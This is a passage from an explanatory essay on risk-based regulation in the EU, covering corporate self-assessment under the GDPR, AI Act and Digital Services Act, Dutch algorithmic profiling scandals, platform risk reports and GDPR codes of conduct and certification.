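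This is reasonable, since a medical device can take years to develop and certify. But it weakens the claim that risk-based duties keep protection up to date, which is true only if the duties apply to old systems as well as new ones.

### Control over what compliance means

When a company assesses its own risks, it decides first which safeguards are enough, and outsiders then have to find fault with its written judgement. Few regulators have the staff to re-examine many of these judgements.

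Companies seldom give this reason in public, but some of their requests are hard to explain without it. In the 2020 consultation, businesses preferred self-assessment and were sceptical of setting up formal governance bodies for AI. DIGITALEUROPE opposed additional guidance on AI literacy while the other duties were on hold, because official advice tends to turn an open duty into a set of expectations. It wanted the literacy duty to remain "principle-based".

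### A written defence

A company that has assessed its risks can point to that assessment if a system harms someone. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that authorities can fine an organisation under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a careful, dated assessment is useful evidence against negligence. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 goes further, giving a defence to a company that discovers a violation through its own internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or a similar recognised one.

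DIGITALEUROPE's objections to the bias safeguards reflect this concern. The group complained that a company required to delete sensitive data after correcting a bias might later be unable to show that it had complied.

Written assessments can also hurt the company. In the sample assessment for the hiring software, the company recorded a high risk that nobody would read some good applications. If it went ahead anyway, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the assessment as strong evidence against it. A precise rule gives the best defence to a company that meets it, because there is little left to argue about. The wish for a defence explains why companies prefer a documented assessment to a vague principle, but not why they would prefer one to a clear threshold.

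### What ambiguous law did inside companies

Consultations record what companies ask for, but Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two American scholars of privacy law, studied what companies did. Their work predates the GDPR and deals with privacy in general, but the privacy officers they interviewed did much the same job as AI governance staff do now.

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders in the field. American privacy law was weak and incomplete on paper, as critics said. But the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, could act against any "unfair or deceptive" practice and decided case by case what this meant for personal data. A company could obey every specific statute and still face action from the FTC. The leading firms therefore tried to work out what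 their customers would regard as a breach of trust, which was harder than checking that forms were complete.

Bamberger and Mulligan then extended the project to Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that they had also interviewed regulators and engineers in the same firms. In *Privacy in Europe*, they complained that the debate over the future GDPR was almost entirely about legal texts and largely ignored what companies did with them.

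*Privacy on the Ground* (2015) compares corporate privacy management in five countries. It was strongest in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous. In France and Spain, where the law was more rule-bound, companies leaned towards compliance procedures and did less to build privacy into their work. One plausible explanation is that legal departments know when they have satisfied a detailed rule, whereas under an open duty someone fairly senior has to keep asking whether the company has done enough.

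This seems to contradict Black's account of British finance, in which uncertain principles led firms to act cautiously and copy one another. The difference may be that the Americans in Bamberger and Mulligan's study were respected specialists at firms that could afford them. Compliance staff in an ordinary firm have less money and influence, and copying a competitor may be the best they can do.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of ambiguity. German law required many companies to appoint a data protection officer and protected that person's independence, which is a fairly precise requirement. Many US states required companies to tell people about data breaches, and the publicity frightened managers into paying attention. The strong results in both countries may owe as much to these specific rules as to the open duties around them, and five countries are too few to tell. The interviews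 concern how companies organised their privacy work, so they don't show whether anyone's data was safer.

Another possible reason for the preference is that open duties give specialists inside a company more authority, because somebody has to interpret those duties. These specialists often draft the reply when a government asks the company what kind of law it wants.

### The same companies ask for clear answers

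Companies that like flexible duties also complain that the duties are unclear. In the AI Pact survey, the most common challenge, named by 75% of respondents, was ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance. The AI literacy duty is very flexible, and 54% said that uncertainty over its meaning had cost them extra money, even though they were already training their staff.

Requests for clarity recur in consultations and industry papers. Many replies to the DRCF asked it to clarify what organisations must do to comply. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reported that respondents to a consultation on the Commission's first AI Act guidelines wanted clearer definitions of terms such as "autonomy". Industry supplied 47.2% of the nearly 400 replies. Willems, writing for European employers in *Digital Omnibus*, asked for clarity and enough time before the high-risk duties began.

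Companies can make these requests and still like flexibility if they want the detail to be optional. A template or technical standard gives protection and certainty to companies that follow it, while those with unusual needs can do something else. The missing standards therefore mattered a great deal to the AI Pact companies. A fifth of those that estimated the effect expected their costs for high-risk systems to rise by at least 80% without standards or similar tools.

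Small firms need detail more than large ones do. If interpreting an open duty takes €15,000 of legal advice, that is €15 per employee in a company of 1,000 and €1,500 per employee in a company of ten. In autumn 2025 the Commission surveyed a panel of small and medium-sized firms and received 106 replies, about a third of them from Greece. The most common difficulty with the AI Act, reported by 30%, was uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied. Asked what would help most, 33% chose templates and toolkits, 27% chose a contact point for free advice, and only 12% chose more guidance documents. Small firms apparently want forms to fill in rather than more explanations of a flexible duty.

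This doesn't mean that small firms want more regulation across the board. In 2020 most of them, like the large companies, wanted to confine new requirements to high-risk uses. But they were almost four times as likely as large companies to think a new law was needed. In 2025 small firms pressed for forceful implementation of the Data Act, an EU law on access to data, while large companies wanted to postpone it by one to two years. Several associations of small firms also warned the Commission against weakening rules that let their members compete on equal terms.

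It is not always clear who speaks for small firms. ACT's *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) asks for "workable, predictable, and proportionate" compliance on behalf of small app developers, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of ACT's funding. Small developers may well want this kind of compliance, but the Commission's panel is better evidence that they do.

### Telling reasons from interests

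Most of the reasons companies give for preferring risk-oriented approaches also fit their interest in saving money or trouble, so the fact that a company benefits proves little about its motives. Cases where the stated reason and the company's interest diverge are more useful, and DIGITALEUROPE's position paper contains several.

| Provision of the AI Act | What the stated reasons would suggest | What DIGITALEUROPE asked for |
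|---|---|---|
| Vendors must register listed systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk duties | Drop it, because the risk is low | Drop it |
| Vendors must register high-risk systems | Keep it, perhaps in a shorter form | Drop it |
| The Commission can write its own specifications if technical standards are missing | Keep it, because companies lack clear guidance | Drop it |
| National authorities can act against a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk | Keep it, because it follows the actual risk | Drop it |

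The power in the last row is strongly risk-based, since it lets an authority consider the harm a system may do even when the system formally complies. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish it because its terms were "overly broad and indeterminate", yet praised the same openness in duties that companies interpret for themselves. Its support for open terms depended on who would interpret them.

DIGITALEUROPE also fears that 27 countries would use the power differently, that a central register would attract hackers, and that the Commission's specifications would discourage investment in technical standards. The first concern is serious, because DIGITALEUROPE probably sincerely wants one method across countries. The risk of hacking is a weaker reason to abolish the register, since the EU could keep sensitive entries confidential, as it already does for some public uses.

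A trade association's paper is also an opening position in a negotiation, and its members may be more moderate. Businesses in the 2020 consultation gave high ratings to binding requirements on human oversight and accuracy. Many people with no compliance costs also supported judging systems by their use. The case for risk-based law therefore doesn't rest on the motives of the companies that favour it, though the case for letting companies grade the risk themselves depends on those motives much more. Consultations can't settle whether companies should grade their own risk. That would take evidence on whether companies spend more on the systems they rate as dangerous.

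## What can go wrong when an organisation judges its own risks?

If the hiring company records a low risk, it can start using the software and save its recruiters weeks of reading. If the record is wrong, the harm falls on rejected applicants, few of whom will learn that software scored them. This conflict of interest is the most obvious objection to self-assessment. Some critics also argue that nobody should put a score on a right, some that companies write assessments instead of protecting people, and some that the worst harms are the hardest to score. These objections can be tested because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to publish their assessments.

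### Can anyone put a score on a right?

Ordinary risk assessment estimates expected losses so that somebody can compare them with the gains. Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, give the example of a new treatment that purifies a lake but is toxic to fish. If the lake holds 100 fish and the treatment is likely to kill 20% of them, the expected loss is 20 fish, and the owner can decide whether clean water is worth that loss. In the same way, if 100 people with disabilities applied to the hiring company and the software wrongly rejected 20 of them, the company could weigh those 20 against the 308 hours it hoped to save.

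Yeung and Bygrave argue that no violation of a fundamental right is trivial. In their view, a right such as the right not to suffer discrimination marks a boundary around a person, and anyone who crosses it without justification commits a serious wrong. Some violations are still worse than others, as reading five years of someone's diaries is worse than reading one private letter.

Gellert, in *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law*, thinks the contrast between rights and risks is overdrawn, because legislators also weigh benefits against harms when they write data protection law, and they attach safeguards to the result. They do this once, for everyone, while a company that assesses its own risks does it again for each project. If Gellert is right, the dispute over rights and risks is partly the older dispute over rules and principles, since both are about who weighs benefits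 against harms and when.

The usual reply to the objection is that risk governs only how much work an organisation must do, and that people's rights stay the same. The EU's data protection authorities took this position in the Article 29 Working Party's *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach in data protection* (2014), partly in answer to supporters of big data who wanted the law to focus less on what companies collect and more on harmful uses. They added that an organisation should not count its own interests when it estimates the risk to other people. Business groups also argued that rights stay the same. *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank funded by companies, describes risk management as a way to calibrate compliance that "does not alter rights or obligations".

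Quelle (2017), in *The ‘Risk Revolution’ in EU Data Protection Law*, argues that legal obligations do vary with risk. If the law requires "appropriate" security, and what is appropriate depends on risk, then a bakery with a password-protected mailbox and a company with thousands of applicants have different legal duties. Rights, however, do not vary with risk. Quelle (2018), in *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation*, gives an example from personal experience, in which a commuter asks a train operator for travel records solely to claim the fares back from an employer. The processing puts the commuter at almost no risk, yet the operator has to answer in full.

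The Court of Justice agreed about rights in October 2023, when it held that a patient could have a first copy of their dental records free of charge even if they wanted it to sue the dentist. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting organisations refuse or charge for requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data, which might apply to the commuter in Quelle's example.

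Quelle therefore seems to be right about duties, and the authorities about rights such as access. An applicant keeps the right to a copy of the score even if the company rates the risk as low. But the authorities' reply leaves a gap, because the applicant's protection against a biased score consists mostly of testing and monitoring, and the company decides how much of either the risk justifies. If the company does less of this work because it rates the risk as low, that comes close to reducing the protection itself.

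To limit the damage, Yeung and Bygrave suggest that an organisation first drop any practice that is clearly a violation, whatever safeguards it could add. Their example is a smart speaker that records everything a household says to target advertisements. Only borderline cases would go on to a risk assessment, and the safeguards would be stricter the more likely and severe a violation was.

This still relies on the organisation to recognise a violation, and Yeung and Bygrave doubt that many can. Human rights law mainly binds governments, so most companies have little experience of it. The official guidance is clearer about what makes processing risky than about how to judge the harm. Some companies have reportedly reacted by assessing every project, which wastes the effort that a risk-based law is meant to save.

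### Who gains from a low score?

A small change in a score can have large consequences. Suppose the hiring company rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and treats 15 or more as high. If it rates a remaining risk as likely (4) and serious (4), the score is 16, and the company must consult the data protection authority and wait at least several weeks. If it rates the same risk as possible (3) and serious (4), the score is 12, and the company can start using the software immediately. A manager who wants the software could choose "possible" over "likely" without lying.

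Classification under the AI Act leaves similar room for judgement. For the 2023 paper *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, experts at the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, classified 106 business systems under the draft Act. They judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not decide about the other 40%. The Commission has since narrowed the wording of the list of high-risk uses and drafted guidelines, so the unclear share is probably smaller now. But when a case is unclear, a vendor has a financial incentive to decide that its system is not high-risk.

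Organisations that assess their own risks know that someone may check their work. South Wales Police scanned the faces of people in crowds, and its impact assessment assumed that this did not infringe anyone's right to private life. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found the assessment deficient for that reason, and also found that the force had not done enough to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. Regulators can check assessments too. In October 2023 Britain's data protection authority warned Snap that it might not have properly assessed the risks of its chatbot, particularly to children. Snap rewrote the assessment, and the authority closed the case in May 2024.

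In both cases, though, an outsider examined the assessment, which is rare. Organisations can keep their assessments private, so the bad ones that become public are mostly those that a court or regulator has examined. Nobody knows how good an ordinary assessment is. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya et al., 2024) reviewed 45 studies and found contradictory results, weak methods and little evidence that the assessments work.

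Many organisations may not write a risk assessment at all. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that Dutch central government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of their AI systems, even though the country had recently been through a scandal over this kind of software.

### Writing about a risk instead of reducing it

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to vague civil rights statutes. They wrote equality policies, ran training courses and set up complaints procedures, which Edelman called symbolic structures. Judges came to treat these as evidence that an employer did not discriminate, without asking whether they made any difference.

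Ari Waldman, an American privacy scholar, argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that the same thing is happening to privacy law. Companies appoint privacy officers, fill in impact assessments and buy compliance software, then present the record as proof that they protect people. Waldman's earlier article, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), challenges Bamberger and Mulligan's favourable account of American privacy officers. Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and other staff, and found that the officers' broad view of privacy often did not reach the people who designed the products. Many engineers understood privacy as little more than giving notice and keeping data secure.

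Defenders of impact assessments reply that having to write something down can change what people do. Yeung and Bygrave think self-assessment might help staff take risks seriously, though they see a real danger of box-ticking. Quelle also sees potential in it, if both organisations and authorities do their part. The evidence on each side comes mainly from interviews, which can't show how often an assessment changes a product.

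In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, another American legal scholar, argues that risk regulation tends to assume that people will adopt a technology, and so tries to repair it instead of asking whether anyone should use it. Kaminski adds that such regulation handles harms badly when they can't be quantified, presents political choices as technical ones, and usually offers no compensation to those it fails to protect. The hiring company would run into the first problem if it compared three ways of making the software fairer but never compared the software with having recruiters read every application.

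The law does not quite force this mistake on the company, because a GDPR assessment must cover whether the processing is necessary, and occasionally it is not. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the city's careful attempt to build software that would pick out welfare applications needing investigation. Amsterdam avoided sensitive data, brought in outside experts and tested for bias. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the software was instead biased against women and Dutch nationals. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

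Amsterdam had spent roughly half a million euros by then, and its politicians wanted to avoid another scandal. A company that sells scoring software has an interest in defending its product, and its customers seldom run a pilot that could embarrass them.

### Harms that a score can miss

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used software to score childcare benefit applications for the likelihood of error or fraud, and for years the software treated applicants without Dutch nationality as a higher risk. Officials checked the applications with high scores but did not learn why the software had picked them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over minor mistakes, and demanded back the whole benefit. Families lost homes and jobs, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

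An assessor who looked only at the software could have rated the risk as modest, since the immediate effect of a wrong score was that an official looked at a file. The harm came from using the score alongside a rule that one small error could cost a family its entire benefit, which the courts upheld for years. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, partly because the tax authority had waited more than a year to ask its own data protection officer about the impact assessment.

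In a second Dutch case, the risk criteria did not include an obvious warning sign such as nationality, but they still led to far more checks on students with a migration background. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, lived close to their parents or attended vocational courses, and sent inspectors to check whether they lived away from home. The minister apologised in March 2024, and the government later set aside about €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

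Haitsma (2025), in *From Risk Regulation to Risk Governance*, explains why discrimination in profiling is difficult to measure in advance. It rarely has a single cause, since strict policies, biased reviewers, opaque software and weak appeals can all contribute, and there is no settled method for tracing it. Two teams investigated DUO, and two others investigated visa software at the foreign ministry. In both cases the teams used different methods and got different results. Fry argues more generally that some dangers of AI are uncertainties whose probability nobody can calculate. Scoring such a danger "3 out of 5" makes the assessment look precise but adds no information.

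Even so, the DUO case is also a reason to measure such harms. A student visited by an inspector could not know that inspectors visited some groups far more often than others, and an explanation of the score would have mentioned only age, course and distance. Exercising individual rights would therefore have revealed very little. Researchers found the pattern by comparing students across the whole group, and a good risk assessment could require this comparison before the first visit. Such harms are much easier to detect with a proper study than with a quick desk estimate.

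The Dutch interior ministry has been writing a guide, the Algoritmekader, to help public bodies deal with these risks. Haitsma, who now works as an AI consultant at the ministry, studied how officials developed it. The resulting advice is to include citizens' views, consult particular groups for particular purposes, and set aside formal time to review what has gone wrong. This is sensible, but a study of how the guide was developed can't show whether public bodies that follow it discriminate less.

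### What the largest platforms published

The DSA covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the risks their services create in four areas:

- illegal content;
- fundamental rights;
- elections, public debate and public security;
- health, wellbeing, the protection of children and gender-based violence.

After assessing their risks, platforms must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, and an independent auditor reviews both the assessment and the measures. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes the last step, in which a platform must correct any deficiencies the auditor finds and document the corrections. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

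Platforms usually rate each risk twice, first as it would be without safeguards and then with them. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, compared these ratings in the reports from 2024. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses five rating tiers.

| Platform | Risk | Rating without safeguards | Rating with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Child sexual abuse material | Tier 5 | Tier 2 |
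| Facebook | Hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Facebook | Breaches of intellectual property | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Child sexual abuse material | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Breaches of intellectual property | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Pinterest | Illegal content | Medium | Low |

The ratings in the last column are all low, whatever the starting point. This could mean the safeguards work well, but a reader cannot check. Snapchat grades severity on three levels and Pinterest on four, while Google uses no levels. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) attributes such differences to the lack of an official method.

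ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) covers three rounds of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. ECNL, a campaigning organisation, judged the reports against its own recommendations, so it was likely to be dissatisfied, but its examples are specific. None of the platforms covered every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. TikTok gave its remaining risk to fundamental rights a single grade, "medium", so a reader can't tell whether the risk was greater to free expression or to children's rights, which is roughly what Yeung and Bygrave feared. YouTube's assessment of privacy dealt mainly with what other companies could see and left out YouTube's own profiling of users for advertising.

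The platforms also tended to trace risks to sources outside their own products. X attributed many of its risks to "bad actors" who misuse all social media. The European Partnership for Democracy, which promotes democratic participation, found the same tendency in platforms' reporting on elections. Arning, of the campaign group Liberties, which worked with the Partnership on the comparison, saw no relevant progress between the 2024 and 2025 reports. Politics seems to have affected some of the text. According to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*, LinkedIn removed references to its earlier commitments on health misinformation, while TikTok expanded what it disclosed about hate speech and elections.

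TikTok reported that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate, but ECNL found that in the first half of 2025 TikTok restored 43% of the posts whose removal users had appealed. YouTube reversed 247,357 of 483,750 decisions, or 51%. An accurate system can have a high reversal rate on appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 20 of the removals are wrong, so it is 98% accurate. If 30 users appeal and 13 of them are right, the platform reverses 43% of the appealed decisions. But the platforms did not explain the figures in their assessments, and outsiders can't tell how many people lost a lawful post and didn't appeal.

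X inferred that one of its labels was about 99% accurate because users appealed it on 2% of labelled posts and won only 1% of those appeals. Out of 100,000 labelled posts, that would be 2,000 appeals and 20 reversals. Those appeals do not show whether the label was correct on the other 98,000 posts.

### What the European Commission found

The Commission has examined some of the same risks with far greater powers, and several of its conclusions concern the quality of the assessments. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million. RTP's *Comissão Europeia multa Temu em 200 milhões por riscos para a saúde* (2026) reports that the Commission concluded Temu had not diligently identified and assessed the risk of illegal products on its site. In July the Commission fined AliExpress, another marketplace, €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

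In October the Commission accepted an action plan from Temu. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu promised an analysis tailored to its own platform and "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures work. Three weeks later the Commission issued preliminary findings on those measures. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu had labelled toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk on paper but did not give them priority for physical checks.

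Other cases concern harms that are harder to count. In February the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling and similar features could put users on autopilot. TikTok told Stokel-Walker (2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) that this was a "categorically false" picture of its service. In November the Commission added that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommendations can lead people from one video about sadness or body image to many more (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The harm comes from the sequence of videos, so checking each one separately would not reveal it.

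In the latest case, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess properly the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 3 December 2026). Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports.

The findings against TikTok and Meta, and the second set against Temu, are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them. The Commission also chose which companies to investigate, so its cases can't show how bad the average assessment is. But its findings match what researchers and campaigners had concluded from the published reports alone, which makes it harder to dismiss either group as biased.

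### Do the proposed safeguards work?

Reformers usually propose four remedies, and the DSA already contains three of them in some form. The first is publication, which the GDPR merely encourages, as Yeung and Bygrave note. Publication clearly helps outsiders. Without it, ECNL could not have compared TikTok's claims with its appeal figures, and nobody could do the same for the hiring company. It has done less to improve what companies write. ECNL found that the reports became better organised over three rounds, but not more informative. American federal agencies have had to publish privacy assessments since 2002, and Bamberger and Mulligan found large differences between the assessments of two agencies adopting similar technology. The better one came from the Department of Homeland Security, which had its own strong privacy office.

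Publishing a risk report might have more effect if companies feared the consequences. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes how a risk to the public becomes a risk to a business, for example when critics can get a platform fined for neglecting free expression. The article also warns that companies produce much of the data their critics rely on, and that groups with money and contacts have more say over what counts as a risk. This is a reason to give researchers access to the data as well as the report.

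Outside audits have a mixed record. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a case where the auditor did its job. Pornhub refused to verify the ages of all its users, arguing that this would send people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still did not introduce the checks. An auditor can expose a weak risk assessment, but it needs an authority to enforce its findings.

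Other audits were weaker or missing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* criticises the first round for including too little on platform design and on the data and methods behind the ratings. KPMG (2026) found that Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit report by December 2025, although the Commission had placed both under the strictest duties in mid-2024. The platforms also choose and pay their auditors. Without an official method, an auditor can judge a client by little except the client's own scale. The regulators could supply a method, but Watolla criticises the first joint report by the EU's national regulators for listing safeguards without identifying which work.

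The evidence on participation is the thinnest. Under the DSA's preamble, platforms should involve the people affected where appropriate, yet ECNL found that X consulted mostly governments and police forces, and that Facebook listed the subjects it had discussed but did not report what anyone had said. Amsterdam did better by asking a council that represents welfare recipients for its opinion. The council opposed the software, but the city carried on anyway and reached a similar conclusion after the pilot. One case proves little, but it suggests that affected people can see problems that developers miss, and that a right to comment is weak if the organisation can ignore the comments. The hiring company could do something similar by showing its plan to applicants and disability groups before it buys the software, and answering their objections in writing.

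The last remedy is to take some decisions away from the assessor. If software that infers job applicants' emotions is banned, the hiring company has no risk to score. But several of the AI Act's bans apply only under a condition that the company still has to assess. As Fry's list of the bans shows, the one on manipulative techniques applies only where they cause "significant harm", so a company has to judge the harm before it knows whether the ban covers its product. The bans have applied only since February 2025, and there is little evidence yet of their effect on what companies build.

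Courts can also set limits. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from many agencies to pick out people who might commit benefit fraud. The government had not revealed how the system worked, so nobody could check whether it discriminated. The court was able to decide without a risk score that the law violated the right to private life, but it ruled more than five years after the law took effect.

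## Where does co-regulation fit, and has it worked under the GDPR?

Authorities rarely see a company's risk assessment before the company starts relying on it. Under co-regulation, a sector writes one set of safeguards, and an authority checks them before anyone can use them as proof of compliance.

Co-regulation is most useful where a law is broad and applies to nearly everyone. Yeung and Bygrave point out that vague wording may do little harm in a close-knit industry such as nuclear power, where people share an understanding of the main terms. The GDPR binds almost everyone who handles personal data, from bakeries to search engines, so its principles give little guidance in advance and most organisations need legal advice. A sector code is meant to create a similar shared understanding among people who do similar work, by giving a word such as "fairly" an agreed meaning.

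Suppose an employers' association wrote a code for software that scores job applications. It might require members to compare shortlisting rates every quarter, have a recruiter read one in 20 of the low-scoring applications, and delete the data after six months. The fairness principle doesn't specify any of these steps. The association could also update its code without waiting for the legislature, if the authority agreed.

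### Where the idea came from

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the best-known version of co-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under what they called enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rulebook, and a public agency approves it or sends it back. The company's inspectors check compliance and report violations, and the agency can punish the company for breaking its own rules. Ayres and Braithwaite expected such rules to fit each business better, change faster and win more commitment from managers. They also foresaw that agencies would have many rulebooks to read and that company inspectors might not be independent.

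They used "co-regulation" only for the version in which an industry association writes the rules and the government oversees or ratifies them. An agency then reads one text instead of hundreds, but that text fits each company less closely.

Dennis Hirsch, an American law professor, applied this thinking to privacy from 2011. He argued that online businesses changed too quickly for officials to write detailed rules, and that voluntary promises had protected people poorly. Codes that needed government approval could use the industry's knowledge without relying on its goodwill. But Hirsch also saw a weakness in this approach, because the side with more knowledge tends to do better in a negotiation.

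Reuben Binns, a British scholar of data protection, described the GDPR's impact assessments in 2017 as a way of regulating self-regulation. The organisation chooses its own safeguards, and the authority mainly checks that it follows the assessment process. Under a code of conduct, the authority has more control because it approves the safeguards themselves.

The EU's 2003 agreement on lawmaking defined co-regulation as a mechanism by which an EU law entrusts recognised parties in the field, such as companies, trade unions or non-governmental organisations, with achieving its objectives. The 2010 directive that Pagallo and colleagues quote adds that these parties and the public authorities share the regulatory role. But the 2003 agreement ruled out co-regulation where fundamental rights were at stake, and the EU's Charter makes data protection a fundamental right.

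The conflict is smaller than it looks because the institutions replaced that agreement in April 2016, two weeks before they adopted the GDPR. A GDPR code also only spells out duties that already bind companies, so a sector has the same obligations with or without a code.

### How a sector gets a code approved

The GDPR, or in full the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), deals with codes of conduct in Articles 40 and 41. Only an association or another body that represents a category of organisations can submit a code, so a single company cannot get its own rulebook approved as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. The procedure has five steps:

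1. The association drafts the code. The GDPR's preamble tells it to consult those concerned, including the people whose data its members process, "where feasible".
2. It submits the draft to a national data protection authority, which first checks that the file is complete. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Codes of Conduct and Monitoring Bodies*, a law firm's summary, lists what the file must contain, including the exact scope of the code, a body to monitor compliance and an account of the consultation.
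3. The authority examines the content.
4. If the code covers processing in several EU countries, the authority must get an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the national authorities sit.
5. The authority approves the code and publishes it. The European Commission can then declare a code that covers several countries valid throughout the EU.

For the third step, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2021) sets out five tests. The code must meet a particular need of the sector, make the GDPR easier to apply, specify how it applies, contain sufficient safeguards, and provide for effective monitoring. A code that merely repeats the GDPR's wording should fail the test of specifying how it applies, whereas one that replaces "no longer than necessary" with "six months" should pass.

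The GDPR uses monitoring bodies to address the worry about company inspectors. The authority accredits a monitoring body only if it is independent, knows the subject, has no conflict of interest and has a public procedure for complaints. If a member breaks the code, the monitoring body must take action, up to suspending or excluding the member, and tell the authority why. The authority keeps all its powers over the member and can withdraw the body's accreditation. Codes for public bodies don't need a monitoring body.

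### What a member gains

An organisation can use its adherence to an approved code of conduct as one element in showing that it complies with the GDPR. This is weaker than the presumption of compliance that comes from following a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2019 on Codes of Conduct and Monitoring Bodies under Regulation 2016/679* (2019) note that adherence doesn't guarantee compliance or give immunity from sanctions.

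An authority deciding on a fine must take adherence to a code into account. It may lower the fine for a member that took the code seriously, or raise it for a member whose breach of the code was directly relevant to the infringement, so joining carries some risk.

The advantage is clearer for a processor. An employer may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and a vendor can cite its adherence to a code to show that it does. All three approved EU-wide codes are for companies that sell services to other organisations, two for cloud computing and one for contractors in clinical research. Commercial pressure probably explains this, since a business customer can demand evidence and switch vendors if it gets none.

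### The EU Cloud Code of Conduct, from draft to complaint

The best-known of these codes took nine years to be approved. In 2012 the Commission brought cloud companies together to write it under the data protection law of the time. The EU's data protection authorities declined to approve the draft in 2015, so the companies rewrote it for the GDPR and submitted it to the Belgian authority. The EDPB gave a favourable opinion in May 2021, and the Belgian authority approved the code a day later.

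The code covers cloud companies only when they act as processors. It turns the GDPR's general duties for processors into a list of controls on matters such as security, subcontracting and customers' audit rights. A company signs up particular services rather than its whole business.

The monitoring body is SCOPE Europe, a Brussels organisation. SCOPE Europe's *Monitoring under GDPR* lists the main conditions of its accreditation as independence, expertise, and established procedures for checking members and handling complaints. A provider must show how its service meets each control before the service can join. SCOPE Europe reviews the evidence, lists the service in a public register and checks it again every year. There are three levels of assurance, ranging from evidence that comes mostly from the provider to evidence fully supported by independent audits.

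Suppose the vendor of the hiring software runs it as a cloud service that has joined the code, and an applicant discovers that the vendor let an undisclosed subcontractor read CVs. The applicant can complain to SCOPE Europe, which can investigate and suspend the service from the code. It can't fine the vendor or compensate the applicant, who would have to go to the data protection authority for a fine and to a court for compensation.

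The code offers little help with a complaint that the software ranks women too low. The employer decided to score applicants, and the code covers how the vendor looks after the employer's data, so a vendor could have an excellent record under the code and still sell a biased product.

### Certification

Certification under Articles 42 and 43 covers one organisation at a time. The hiring company could ask a certification body to check how it processes applicants' data. The body uses criteria approved by a national authority or, for a European Data Protection Seal, by the EDPB. Every EU country recognises the seal. National authorities can also issue certificates themselves.

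The company must give the certifier full access to the processing. A certificate lasts at most three years and can be renewed, and the certifier must withdraw it if the company no longer meets the criteria. The certifier's accreditation lasts at most five years. As with codes, a certificate doesn't reduce the company's responsibility under the GDPR.

A GDPR certificate covers particular processing operations, so a company that calls itself "GDPR-certified" is claiming too much. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't count as a GDPR certificate, because a GDPR certifier has to examine what the company does with the data as well as how it manages risks.

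### How many codes and seals there are

In July 2024, more than six years after the GDPR began to apply, the European Commission counted only eight approved codes of conduct, two for the whole EU and six national. Businesses told it that codes had great potential, but that they were discouraged from writing any by slow approval, a lack of engagement from the data protection authorities, and demanding requirements, especially the need for an accredited monitoring body. Some codes waited while the authorities discussed the same issues in their own guidelines. The Commission asked the authorities for clear timelines and more active help.

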